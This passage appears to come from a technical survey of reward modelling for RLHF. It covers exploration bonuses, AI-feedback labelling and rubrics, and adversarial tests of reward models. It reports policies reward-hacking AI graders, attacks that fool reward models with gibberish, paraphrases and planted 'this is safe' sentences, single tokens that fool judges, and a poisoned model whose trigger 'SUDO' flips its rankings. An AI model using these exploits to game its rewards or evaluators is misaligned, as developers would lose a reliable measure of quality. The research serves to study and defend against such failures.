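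Human raters would also slow the method down. It updates after every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels would require more than 300 updates, and each would have to wait for people to finish labelling. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests waiting so that their labellers always had work. With a queue that long, labels would arrive about 16 batches late, and the method would lose some of the benefit of freshness. Other teams would find it hard to check the result because the prompts are internal to Google, and Asghari and colleagues say they did not aim to give enough detail to reproduce it.

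### Optimism where evidence is thin

Lowering the score of answers that labellers have rarely seen, known as pessimism, makes sense when no more labels are coming. If the developer can still collect labels, it may work better to give the policy a bonus for trying those answers. A rater then compares them, and the bonus shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to online DPO, which has no separate reward model. Their method, DEPO, represents each answer as a list of 512 numbers taken from the language model's internal activity. A pair of answers becomes the difference between the two lists, ψ. The bonus is proportional to

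√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where V is a matrix that records how often past comparisons have differed in each direction.

Suppose the only features are length and friendliness, V starts with a 1 for each, and raters have compared 99 pairs that differed by one unit of length and were equally friendly. The entry for length is now 100, and the entry for friendliness is still 1. A new pair that differs by one unit of length gets √(1/100), or 0.1, while a pair that differs by one unit of friendliness gets 1. The policy therefore has ten times as much incentive to try a change in friendliness as another change in length. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the method when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but nobody knows how closely a language model's internal activity meets that condition.

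The DEPO experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. An 8-billion-parameter reward model both provided the labels and judged the main comparison, so this experiment is as circular as Google's. On held-out prompts, DEPO had a win rate of 74.1%, compared with 73.2% for the best earlier method with a bonus and 72.5% for online DPO without one. These differences are small, given margins of error of 0.5 to 0.7 points. AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark with a different judge, gives better evidence for exploration. DEPO scored 41.6 on it and ordinary online DPO scored 36.1, though the best earlier bonus method reached 40.1.

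Zhang and colleagues measured coverage, meaning how widely the collected pairs spread across the 512 directions. Coverage is closer to the cause of reward hacking than a win rate is, though they did not test for hacking itself. The ten most common directions accounted for 69% of the variation with ordinary online DPO and 59% with DEPO, so DEPO's comparisons were more varied, at least as the language model represents them. This does not show whether the extra variety included answers that a policy might later exploit.

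They also varied which policy generated the answers. In one version, both came from the current policy; in the other, one came from the previous round's policy and one from the starting model. After three rounds the win rates were close, at 92.5% and 91.7%, but the average reward was 0.21 with current answers and −2.63 with the older ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the older pairs were too easy, because choosing a good answer over a bad one from the starting model confirms something the policy has already learned.

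### More prompts for the same reward model

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, kept the reward model fixed and trained the policy on more than 200,000 prompts. The average reward rose steadily throughout, but scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks rose quickly at first and then almost stopped rising. This finding is narrower than the claim Asghari and colleagues cite it to support, that ordinary RLHF barely improves even with far more preference data.

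This result concerns policy training, because the extra prompts came with no new comparisons. It is expected with offline feedback, since once the policy has learned what it can from a fixed reward model, further training improves little besides the proxy reward. Benchmark scores flattened but did not fall, so this was not overoptimisation in the strict sense. However, the widening gap between the reward and the benchmarks suggests that the policy was finding ways to raise its reward without getting better.

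Hou and colleagues got more encouraging results when they increased the reward model's own training data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions and varied either the number of questions or the number of sample solutions to each. Increasing either number helped the reward model pick better answers in best-of-n sampling. For a dataset of a given size, adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. Aouad and colleagues' experiment could not separate these two effects. Hou and colleagues' labels recorded whether each solution was correct, so the result may not carry over to human preferences.

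Hou and colleagues found that policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter reward model did better on reasoning than those trained with a 9-billion-parameter one, but worse on general chat, as measured by AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of how well answers suit users. They suspect that the larger model had fitted noise in the preference data. If so, this is an exception to the usual finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit.

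Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for reward hacking by reading the answers. The ByteDance team added five million prompts to an existing set of one million. For tasks with a known solution, a program checked the policy's answer or an AI judge compared it with that solution. For other tasks, the judge compared the policy's answer with the one that an ordinary reward model had rated best among several from the starting model. Adding the five million prompts left the overall test score unchanged at 37.7. The score peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

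The judge rated the policy's answer above the reference answer on about 90% of the new prompts. The researchers read a selection of the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that exploited the judge. Exploitation was more frequent and severe at higher scores, so an implausibly high score was a useful warning sign.

Shen and colleagues then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, because they considered these harder both to learn from and to exploit. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results. They also put programming and mathematics first in training. Together, the two changes raised overall test scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Scores in a human evaluation rose from 64.4 to 67.6, which makes it unlikely that the policy had just found a new way to exploit the AI judge.

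In the same study, test scores on tasks with program checkers rose throughout training. Where the judge had a known solution, scores rose until about step 2,800, and where it had none, until about step 2,100. This is reasonable evidence that a reward is harder to exploit when it has a correct answer to refer to. However, each kind of reward applied to different tasks, and creative writing may stop improving earlier than mathematics for other reasons.

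Fresh labels might have delayed the decline, but Shen and colleagues also mention that the policy's answers became steadily less varied during training, which repeated rounds don't fix. This makes online feedback less useful, because a rater has little basis for choosing between two nearly identical answers. Drawing 16 answers and picking the most informative pair helps only while the 16 still differ.

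Selecting prompts also leaves the reward model's errors uncorrected. The policy has fewer opportunities to learn to exploit them, but the reward model would still give inflated scores to the same patterns if a later round of training reintroduced the discarded prompts.

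## Replacing or multiplying human labels with AI feedback

Human labellers are too slow for a method that needs new labels after every 64 comparisons. A language model can compare two answers in seconds, so many developers now use one for some or all of the labelling. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An AI rater can produce more labels than human raters can, and it can label the policy's current outputs. But the reward model then learns to predict another model's choices, which may differ from people's.

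### Labelling a pair from written principles

Suppose a developer wants a label for two answers about descaling a kettle. The developer writes a principle, such as "choose the answer that is more accurate and leaves out no step that affects safety". A program puts the principle, the question and the two answers into a prompt that asks an AI rater which answer fits the principle better. The rater gives the first answer a probability of 0.8. The rater may favour whichever answer comes first, so the program asks again with the order swapped. The same answer now gets 0.6, which makes the average 0.7.

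Training can use this number directly. If P is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the first answer wins, the loss is

−0.7 log P − 0.3 log(1 − P)

which is smallest when P is 0.7, a score gap of 0.85. A human label records only which answer won, so the AI label carries more information. But the 0.7 measures the rater's own confidence, and the share of people who would choose the first answer could be quite different.

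The best-known early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), which uses a list of written principles. Wang and Xiong (2025) explain in *AUTORULE* that these principles guided both the revision of answers and the choice between them, but were not used directly as scores. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) cites Constitutional AI and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, as evidence that AI feedback gives results comparable to human feedback and is easier to scale. Similar overall results may not reveal errors that human and AI raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

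### A small checked set and a large machine-labelled one

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a modest amount of human checking to guide large-scale AI labelling. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking and relabelling.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. An AI model wrote notes on each pair, including the type of task, how objective the choice was and what a good answer would need. Human annotators then corrected the notes and labelled a subset, the gold set. They had to check facts with a search engine and could consult AI models, but had to make the final judgement themselves.

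In each round, the team trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the gold set. They then retrieved unlabelled pairs similar to the gold pairs, with more for those on which the reward model did poorly. If it gave the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.9. Several AI models labelled the retrieved pairs by repeated voting, with similar gold pairs and their human labels in the prompt as examples.

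The second stage extended this to tens of millions of pairs without further human labels. A pair stayed in if the reward model agreed with its existing label; otherwise, the AI raters decided. An error shared by the reward model and the original label passes this filter unchecked. Liu and colleagues also filtered pairs with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, but this model can catch such an error only if that data contains something similar.

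The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The team used seven because higher scores on the best-known one, RewardBench, no longer meant higher scores on the others. On the hardest pairs in a test of style bias, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the 8-billion-parameter model was 86.5% accurate, compared with 54.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

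Some evidence also suggests that the reward models hold up under optimisation. On five best-of-n tasks with known right answers, performance kept improving as n grew for reward models of every size, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter one on a set of science questions. Correct answers are a better standard than another reward model's score, though best-of-n sampling puts less pressure on a reward model than long reinforcement learning does.

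The quality of the labels mattered far more than their number. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. In a separate single-round test, filtering the new pairs with AI raters raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Putting similar human-labelled examples in the AI raters' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over AI raters alone.

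Liu and colleagues also varied the help that human annotators received. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the AI-written notes and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants. The batches of pairs initially differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain almost certainly isn't. This is good evidence for giving raters more help, and it suggests that the AI models of 2025 were more useful as assistants to human raters than as replacements for them.

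### Synthetic pairs without new text

A developer with only 1,000 comparisons can also create more by altering the existing ones. Usually, a language model writes new answers and another model labels them. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents a method, LENS, that doesn't require writing new answers. It works on embeddings, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text.

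LENS trains a small network to compress each answer's embedding into 16 numbers and rebuild the embedding from them. The training also pushes preferred and rejected answers apart. LENS then adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers and rebuilds the embedding, which now represents a slightly different answer that nobody has written. Each altered answer keeps its original label. Making one noisy copy of each answer in a pair turns one comparison into four, because either version of the preferred answer can go with either version of the rejected one. The reward model is another small network that takes embeddings as input, so it doesn't need any text.

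The noise must be small enough that the preference labels still hold. Tao and colleagues prove that the reward gap between two altered answers is at least the original gap minus two terms, one for reconstruction error and one proportional to σ√d, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of compressed values. When d is 16, raising σ from 0.1 to 1 raises σ√d from 0.4 to 4, which could easily reverse a preference. In their experiments, σ = 0.1 worked best, and both smaller and larger values gave worse reward models.

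With eight times as much data, LENS raised the gold reward of best-of-16 answers from 1.43 to 2.20 on a set of assistant conversations. Generating text raised it to 1.93 and took 3.6 hours, while LENS took 0.2. Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the answers each reward model selected, and GPT-4 preferred the LENS version 61% of the time. No person judged either result, since the gold scores came from a Skywork reward model and the preferences from GPT-4.

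Real comparisons still helped much more than synthetic ones. Starting from 100 real pairs, LENS raised the gold reward from 0.68 to 0.93 with four times as much data, while 1,000 real pairs alone reached 1.43. The method creates examples similar to answers that people have already compared, so it provides no information about the 600-word kettle answer if all the labelled answers are short. If a labeller preferred an agreeable falsehood, every altered copy repeats that mistake.

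### A few dozen examples

*Activation Reward Models* turns a general-purpose model into a judge with as few as 12 labelled examples, without changing the model's weights. The researchers show the model examples of correct judgements and record the average output of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They then search for the heads that matter most for the task. To score a new answer, they replace those heads' outputs with the recorded averages and take the probability the model gives to the word "Yes".

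With 130 examples, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.0% to 77.2%. The gain was much larger on PreferenceHack, the researchers' own test of reward hacking. Each pair in the test contains a correct answer and a wrong one that GPT-4o-mini made longer, more structured or more positive in tone. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the correct answer, so guessing would score 50%.

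| Judge | Longer | More structured | More positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen, majority of three votes | 1.4% | 41.9% | 88.7% |
| Qwen, eight examples in the prompt | 8.7% | 47.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen, activations from 80 examples | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% |

Without examples, both models almost always chose the long wrong answer. The improvement to 78.4% may not mean that the model got better at recognising correct answers. The 80 examples had the same bias as the test pairs, and the wrong answer was presumably the longer one in nearly all of them. A model that had only learned to prefer short answers would do just as well, but it would mark down a kettle answer for including the rinsing step. Adding some pairs with a long correct answer and a short wrong one would settle this.

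### Judges that reason first

Some AI raters write out an analysis before they give a verdict. Liu and colleagues' comparisons suggest that this helps most when the judge can work out the right answer by reasoning. On a benchmark of difficult pairs, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high increased its accuracy from 83% to 100% on coding and from 69% to 90% on reasoning problems, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge questions. More reasoning can help a judge trace through a program, but it can't supply a fact the judge never learned. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, which scores responses without reasoning, got 77% on the knowledge questions, though its overall accuracy was lower than o3-mini's at medium or high effort.

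These benchmark accuracies may not predict how a judge performs in training. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were more accurate than their immediate judges but usually did worse in training.

### Rubrics and extracted rules

A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of criteria for one particular prompt. An AI grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and in the simplest version

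reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A rubric for the kettle question might give 5 points for saying to rinse the kettle, 3 for the ratio of vinegar to water, and 2 for a warning not to add bleach. An answer with the rinsing step and the warning but no ratio gets 7/10. A developer can read and correct a rubric, unlike the weights of a reward model.

Writing good criteria takes expertise, so Wang and Xiong extracted them from comparisons. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, explain the preferred choice in each of 256 pairs, then turn the explanations into rules and merge the duplicates. During training, a smaller model checks each answer against every rule. An answer that satisfies a share s of the rules gets 10s − 7.5 points added to the ordinary reward model's score, so satisfying all of them adds 2.5 points and satisfying half subtracts 2.5.

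The resulting policy won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 after a correction for length, while the best policy without the rules won 16.8%. Wang and Xiong also trained for two passes through the data to look for reward hacking. Two of the three baselines got worse after about 50 steps, but the policy with the rules did not. The third baseline, tuned to control length, also held up on prompts like those in the training data but finished about 5 points behind on other prompts. The two-pass test used only 128 prompts, so a gap of that size at a single point in training could be chance. All these results come from an AI judge.

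Much of the benefit may come from a known bias and a sensible instruction from the researchers, rather than from the rules themselves. Wang and Xiong told the grader to count a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise. A version with neither this condition nor the rescaling of the rule score had a win rate of only 14.5%. A version that lacked just one of the two reached 16.5%, no better than the best baseline.

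### Errors that more AI labels leave in place

The main objection to AI feedback is that its errors are systematic. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers write an AI judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias covers tendencies such as favouring long or flattering answers. More judgements average out the noise but not the bias. The voting results fit this well. Taking the majority of three votes left Qwen's accuracy on the length test at 1.4%. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, even 32 votes from J1, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning judge, improved its prediction of human preferences only from 66.3% to 67.0%.

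A panel of different judges, like an ensemble of reward models, cannot correct a bias that all its members share, and such overlap is common. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench came from the same base model or had very similar training data.

Wang and colleagues argue that a reward from AI feedback inherits the rater's blind spots, which the policy can then learn to exploit. The problem is worse if the policy has the same blind spots. If both models have learned the same false claim from similar text, the policy will write it without needing to explore, and the rater will approve it.

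### Policies trained against AI graders

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's reward from an AI grader was undeserved. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three more capable models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly started to credit and calculated the share that all three models rejected.

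With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The two figures have different denominators, but the contrast shows that a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers can be very misleading once a policy starts to optimise against it. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with physician-written rubrics, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

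The strong grader did much better. The panel rejected 15–21% of newly credited medical criteria and 19–28% of science ones. These rates showed no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended.

The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of the mistakes, the grader gave credit to an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. In about a fifth, it gave credit to an answer that only touched on the right topic. This supports the idea that AI graders share blind spots, but both graders came from OpenAI, so those from other developers may not share them.

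With the rubric, the panel of models preferred the medical policy trained under the strong grader to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. When Mahmoud and colleagues removed the rubric and asked only which answer was better, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

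Better grading could not have prevented this, because the rubrics left out much of what makes an answer good. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% to criteria that require its claims to be true or require it to omit something. The policy was therefore rewarded much more for adding material than for getting it right. The padded kettle answer would score well under such a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the evidence for this explanation is correlational, since they did not retrain a policy with rebalanced rubrics.

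Their panel is also made up of AI models. On individual criteria, its members agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but this agreement does not validate their overall preferences. The panel's most likely bias is towards long answers, which would have favoured the trained policy, so its preference for the starting model is more convincing.

### The case for AI feedback

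Defenders of AI feedback can point to the improvement from a better grader. In judgements made without a rubric, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the loss in overall quality from 2.3 points to 1.0 in medicine and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science. Larger policies did not cancel this improvement, since those with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one did.

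Developers can also stop training before exploitation does much damage. Mahmoud and colleagues sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Under the weak grader, the training reward was still at or near its highest when the run ended, so developers could not have used it to decide when to stop. The method needs no outside judge, but it cannot detect problems the rubric doesn't cover.

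Other papers try to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step and reports better scores from a stronger judge on unfamiliar benchmarks. It isn't obvious why this works. If all criteria have equal weight, the average reward over many random subsets equals the full rubric's reward, so the policy's overall incentive hardly changes. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, which seems a more direct answer to missing criteria.

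The best argument for AI feedback is that its biases are easy to measure and correct. Human raters also make systematic errors, but nobody can test a workforce on thousands of pairs overnight or change its habits with 80 examples. Liu and colleagues used human-labelled examples to improve AI labels without having people check every pair. But this kind of correction requires examples of the error, so someone has to find the error first.

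## Searching for answers that fool reward models

Adversarial testing usually counts the bad answers that a reward model scores above good ones. Developers can use this count to compare reward models, but it depends on how hard the researchers searched and on whether the answers counted as bad really are bad.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack on a reward model succeeds when a worse answer outscores a better one. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) argue in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that this makes reward models easier to test than chatbots, because the tester only has to compare two scores and doesn't need to define a harmful reply.

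Someone still has to decide which answer is worse. Tamber and colleagues start from answers that a benchmark has already labelled as worse, edit them, and assume they stay worse. That assumption is safe for typos but less safe when a program swaps in plausible words and keeps whichever versions score higher. A hundred such swaps could turn a poor kettle answer into nonsense, but they could also add the missing rinsing step. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some swaps that raised scores may have been reasonable in context.

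Attack success rates often cover only the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before the attack. Suppose one reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and an attack flips 32 of them, while another ranks 40 correctly and the attack flips 16. The success rate is 40% for both, but the first model still ranks 48 pairs correctly and the second only 24.

### Fixed pairs of good and bad answers

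The simplest test is a fixed set of answers with known flaws. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of exploitation. The bad answers cite fake authority, skip a reasoning step, drop necessary caveats, answer a slightly different question, or hide a mistake behind polished writing.

For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to contain one flaw, and three law students reviewed the rewritten answers. The bad answers are about 1% longer on average than the good ones, so length bias has little effect on the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

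Liu, Bo and colleagues tested eight open reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs. Overall accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%, but it varied widely between patterns. One 3-billion-parameter model, GRM-Llama-3.2, got 74% overall and 100% on one type of broken reasoning. When the flaw was a missing caveat, it preferred the good answer only 21% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. For example, if a lawyer's "probably unenforceable in most states" were changed to "unenforceable", the model would usually prefer the second version.

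Larger models were not reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter model scored 80%, while the best 8-billion-parameter model scored 84%. Each legal pattern has only about 70 test pairs, so a ten-point difference between two models on one pattern could be chance, but chance can't explain a score of 21%.

### Editing out a known error

The same paper proposes a cheap repair, also called HARVE. In the reward models it applies to, the network turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and the score is a weighted sum of them, w·h. HARVE changes only the weights w. For each pattern that a reward model handles badly, the researchers take the training pairs it gets wrong, of which there are at most about 20, and average the difference in h between the bad answer and the good one. Scaled to length one, this average is a direction v. With a single direction, the edit is

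new w = w − α(w·v)v

Suppose h has only two entries, care and confidence, with weights of 1 and 2. In the pairs that fool the model, the bad answers are less careful and more confident, and v is (−0.6, 0.8). Moving one unit along v raises the score by 1.0. With α at 1, the weights become 1.6 and 1.2, and the same move no longer changes the score. With α at 1.25, they become 1.75 and 1.0, and the move lowers the score by 0.25.

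Liu, Bo and colleagues chose an α above 1 for every model, and 2.5 for one of them. The edited models therefore penalise what they used to reward, and the model with an α of 2.5 penalises it 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward it. This could lower the scores of answers that are confident for good reason. The test would not detect this, because the exploitative answer in each pair is the bad one.

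HARVE raised accuracy on the patterns it targeted from 46–75%, depending on the model, to 79–92%. It also beat fine-tuning on the same examples for all eight models. On the remaining patterns, three of the eight models got worse, by up to 1.9 points. Seven improved on the hard section of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, although the researchers had chosen α partly by looking at RM-Bench scores.

Length bias does not explain the errors. When the researchers removed only the part of each direction associated with longer and more elaborate writing, accuracy on the targeted patterns fell by 0.8 points on average, whereas removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7 points.

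### Rewordings that should not matter

Another kind of test changes both answers in ways that should not affect which one ranks higher. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to the pairs in RewardBench, including adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation, translating text into Spanish and back, and renaming variables in computer programs. They tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models, and all became less accurate, in many cases falling below chance.

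In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so a reward model can evidently get part of its score on these problems by recognising the layout. The swap was one of 28 changes they made. Among the seven models they tested that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of those changes.

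*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a more targeted version of this test on four reward models. The researchers measured which words in each answer most affected its score and had GPT-4o rephrase them without changing the meaning. They repeated this until the ranking of the two answers flipped, up to 15 times. In conversations about harmful topics, this reversed the ranking of 31% to 53% of the pairs that the models had first ranked correctly.

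They also tried adding a sentence to the better answer warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and one to the worse answer saying it was safe. With five such pairs of sentences to try, they reversed the models' preferences in between 27% and 76% of cases. On questions of fact, one of the four models, Beaver-7B, reversed its preference in 99% of cases.

These figures probably overstate the error, because the researchers assume that people would still rank the altered answers as before. A false warning at the end of a good answer makes it worse, and some readers might reasonably prefer the other one. The paraphrases are not always neutral either. In one example, a gentle reply to someone who drinks to relax is changed to open with "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which many people would find flippant. The pairs on questions of fact have a further problem, because answers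 were labelled false using an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. The two strongest reward models, both from the Skywork family, agreed with those labels only 28% of the time before any attack.

The paper also tests a small learned correction to the reward model's score, based on features inside the network. For the larger Skywork model, the correction restored the right order in 81% of the pairs of conversations about harm that were flipped by added sentences, but in only 21% of those flipped by paraphrasing. Paraphrasing is much harder to correct because it spreads its effect over many words, whereas a stock phrase leaves a recognisable trace in the network.

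### Letting a program search

A program can try far more changes to an answer than a person could list. Tamber and colleagues began with 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones. At each step, their program tried 256 small edits to a bad answer and kept the 16 highest-scoring versions, for up to 512 steps. Against an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model, typos and misplaced words eventually made 93% of the bad answers outscore the good one. Plausible word swaps did the same for 99%, after about 49 edits on average.

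They also inserted random, unrelated sentences into good answers, which raised the score only about 2% of the time. A policy could still exploit the reward model, because it doesn't have to insert sentences at random. If each sentence had an independent 2% chance of raising the score, trying 100 of them would give an 87% chance of finding at least one that worked.

Earlier automated searches with reinforcement learning, such as Adv-RM, kept to readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used gibberish instead, so nobody needs to judge whether the high-scoring answers are bad. A language model represents text as a series of numbers, each standing for a token in its vocabulary. The researchers had an attacking model answer a prompt, then looked up the answer's numbers in a different model's vocabulary, which turned a sensible answer into gibberish.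 In a second version, the two models shared a vocabulary, which the researchers shuffled. They then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning to raise the gibberish's score.

They targeted two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models. One ranked first on RewardBench 2 (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. The table gives average scores on 100 prompts and, in brackets, the share of gibberish answers that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

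| Text | Skywork model built on Llama | Skywork model built on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1%) |
| Gibberish from another vocabulary | 33.6 (97.6%) | 16.9 (97.9%) |
| Gibberish from a shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the Llama-based reward model gave GPT-5's story 30.6 and gave 43.8 to repeated fragments of computer code mixed with several languages. On the table's averages, the shuffled gibberish scored 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap implies that only one person in about 260 billion would prefer GPT-5's answer.

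AI judges have similar weaknesses. Zhang, Huo and colleagues cite *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) and other work as evidence that adding a word such as "Solution", or even a single colon, can earn an answer a high score whatever its quality. They also cite a case where a trivial model scored well on automatic benchmarks because structured nonsense disrupted the template that a judge was filling in.

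### What a failed attack shows

A low success rate may only mean that the search was too weak. Tamber and colleagues show this with a retriever, a model that scores documents for a search engine, after training it to resist typos. A small search succeeded against 9% of documents, while one that scored about 16 times as many versions succeeded against 78%.

Testing with random gibberish also makes reward models look more robust than they are. On the Llama-based Skywork model, random gibberish never scored higher than GPT-5's answers. The attacking model, using the shuffled vocabulary, beat those answers only 1.1% of the time before training but every time by the end of it. Kwa and colleagues' automated search found no string that scored far above average, but this may therefore reflect the limits of the search more than the robustness of the reward models.

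One of the four reward models in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* was trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. In the conversations about harm, it had the highest initial accuracy of the four, 74%, and was the hardest to fool with paraphrases or added sentences, so someone who didn't know its trigger word would have picked it as the most robust. But putting that word, "SUDO", in the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings.

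### Errors that training would and would not find

A successful attack doesn't show that a policy would find the same error. Suppose the starting model shows some behaviour with probability p, and a policy switches to it entirely. The KL divergence is then log(1/p), so with a penalty of weight β the switch pays only if it raises the average reward by more than

β × log(1/p)

If the starting model leaves out a necessary caveat in one answer in ten, always leaving it out adds a KL penalty of 0.23 points with β at 0.1. If it uses an opening that fools the judge once in 10,000 answers, always using that opening adds a penalty of 0.92 points. Both penalties are small, and ordinary training would sample both behaviors many times.

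The gibberish is about 2,000 tokens long. Even if its repetitions led the starting model to give each token a probability of one half, which is a generous assumption, the penalty for the whole string would be about 142 points, far more than the 26 it gains over a good answer. With β at 0.01, the penalty would fall to 14 points, less than the gain, and the policy would be rewarded for writing the gibberish if it could find it.

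A normal policy would have difficulty finding this gibberish. It starts by writing sensible text and rarely tries anything else. Zhang, Huo and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their attacking model produced gibberish from the first step, so it always had some gibberish scores to learn from. In one version of the attack, the first 1,800 or so tokens scored only about 7 points, well below GPT-5's answers, and the score passed 30 only when the researchers included the last few hundred tokens. A policy that drifted gradually towards gibberish would lose reward for most of the way.

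The gibberish therefore shows that the reward model makes enormous errors, but it is weak evidence that RLHF would run into these particular ones. The missing caveats in RewardHackBench are much less striking but probably more dangerous. Attack results would be easier to interpret if researchers also reported how likely an ordinary language model was to write each successful answer.

Fixed tests have the opposite weakness. Their answers are mostly plausible, but the researchers chose the flaws before the policy existed, and the policy may learn a flaw they didn't include. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader made few mistakes on medical answers until a policy began to train against it.

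Comparing answers only within pairs can hide errors too. Wu and colleagues found that some rewordings hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically. Suppose a good answer scores 2 and a bad one scores 1, and a change of format adds 3 points to each. The reward model still ranks the good answer higher in both pairs, so its accuracy is perfect. But the reformatted bad answer now scores 4, more than the good answer in its original format. A policy can choose the format as well as the content, so it can gain 3 points by changing the format but only 1 by replacing the bad answer with the good one.

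### Whether test results predict better policies

Coste et al., Rafailov et al. and Raychev et al. all found that a reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons poorly predicted the quality of the resulting policy. The evidence on adversarial tests is more limited but somewhat more encouraging. Wu et al. trained two reward models on the same human ratings, and also trained one of them to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase.

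| RewardBench category | Original accuracy: ordinary model | Original accuracy: paraphrase-trained | Accuracy after changes: ordinary model | Accuracy after changes: paraphrase-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

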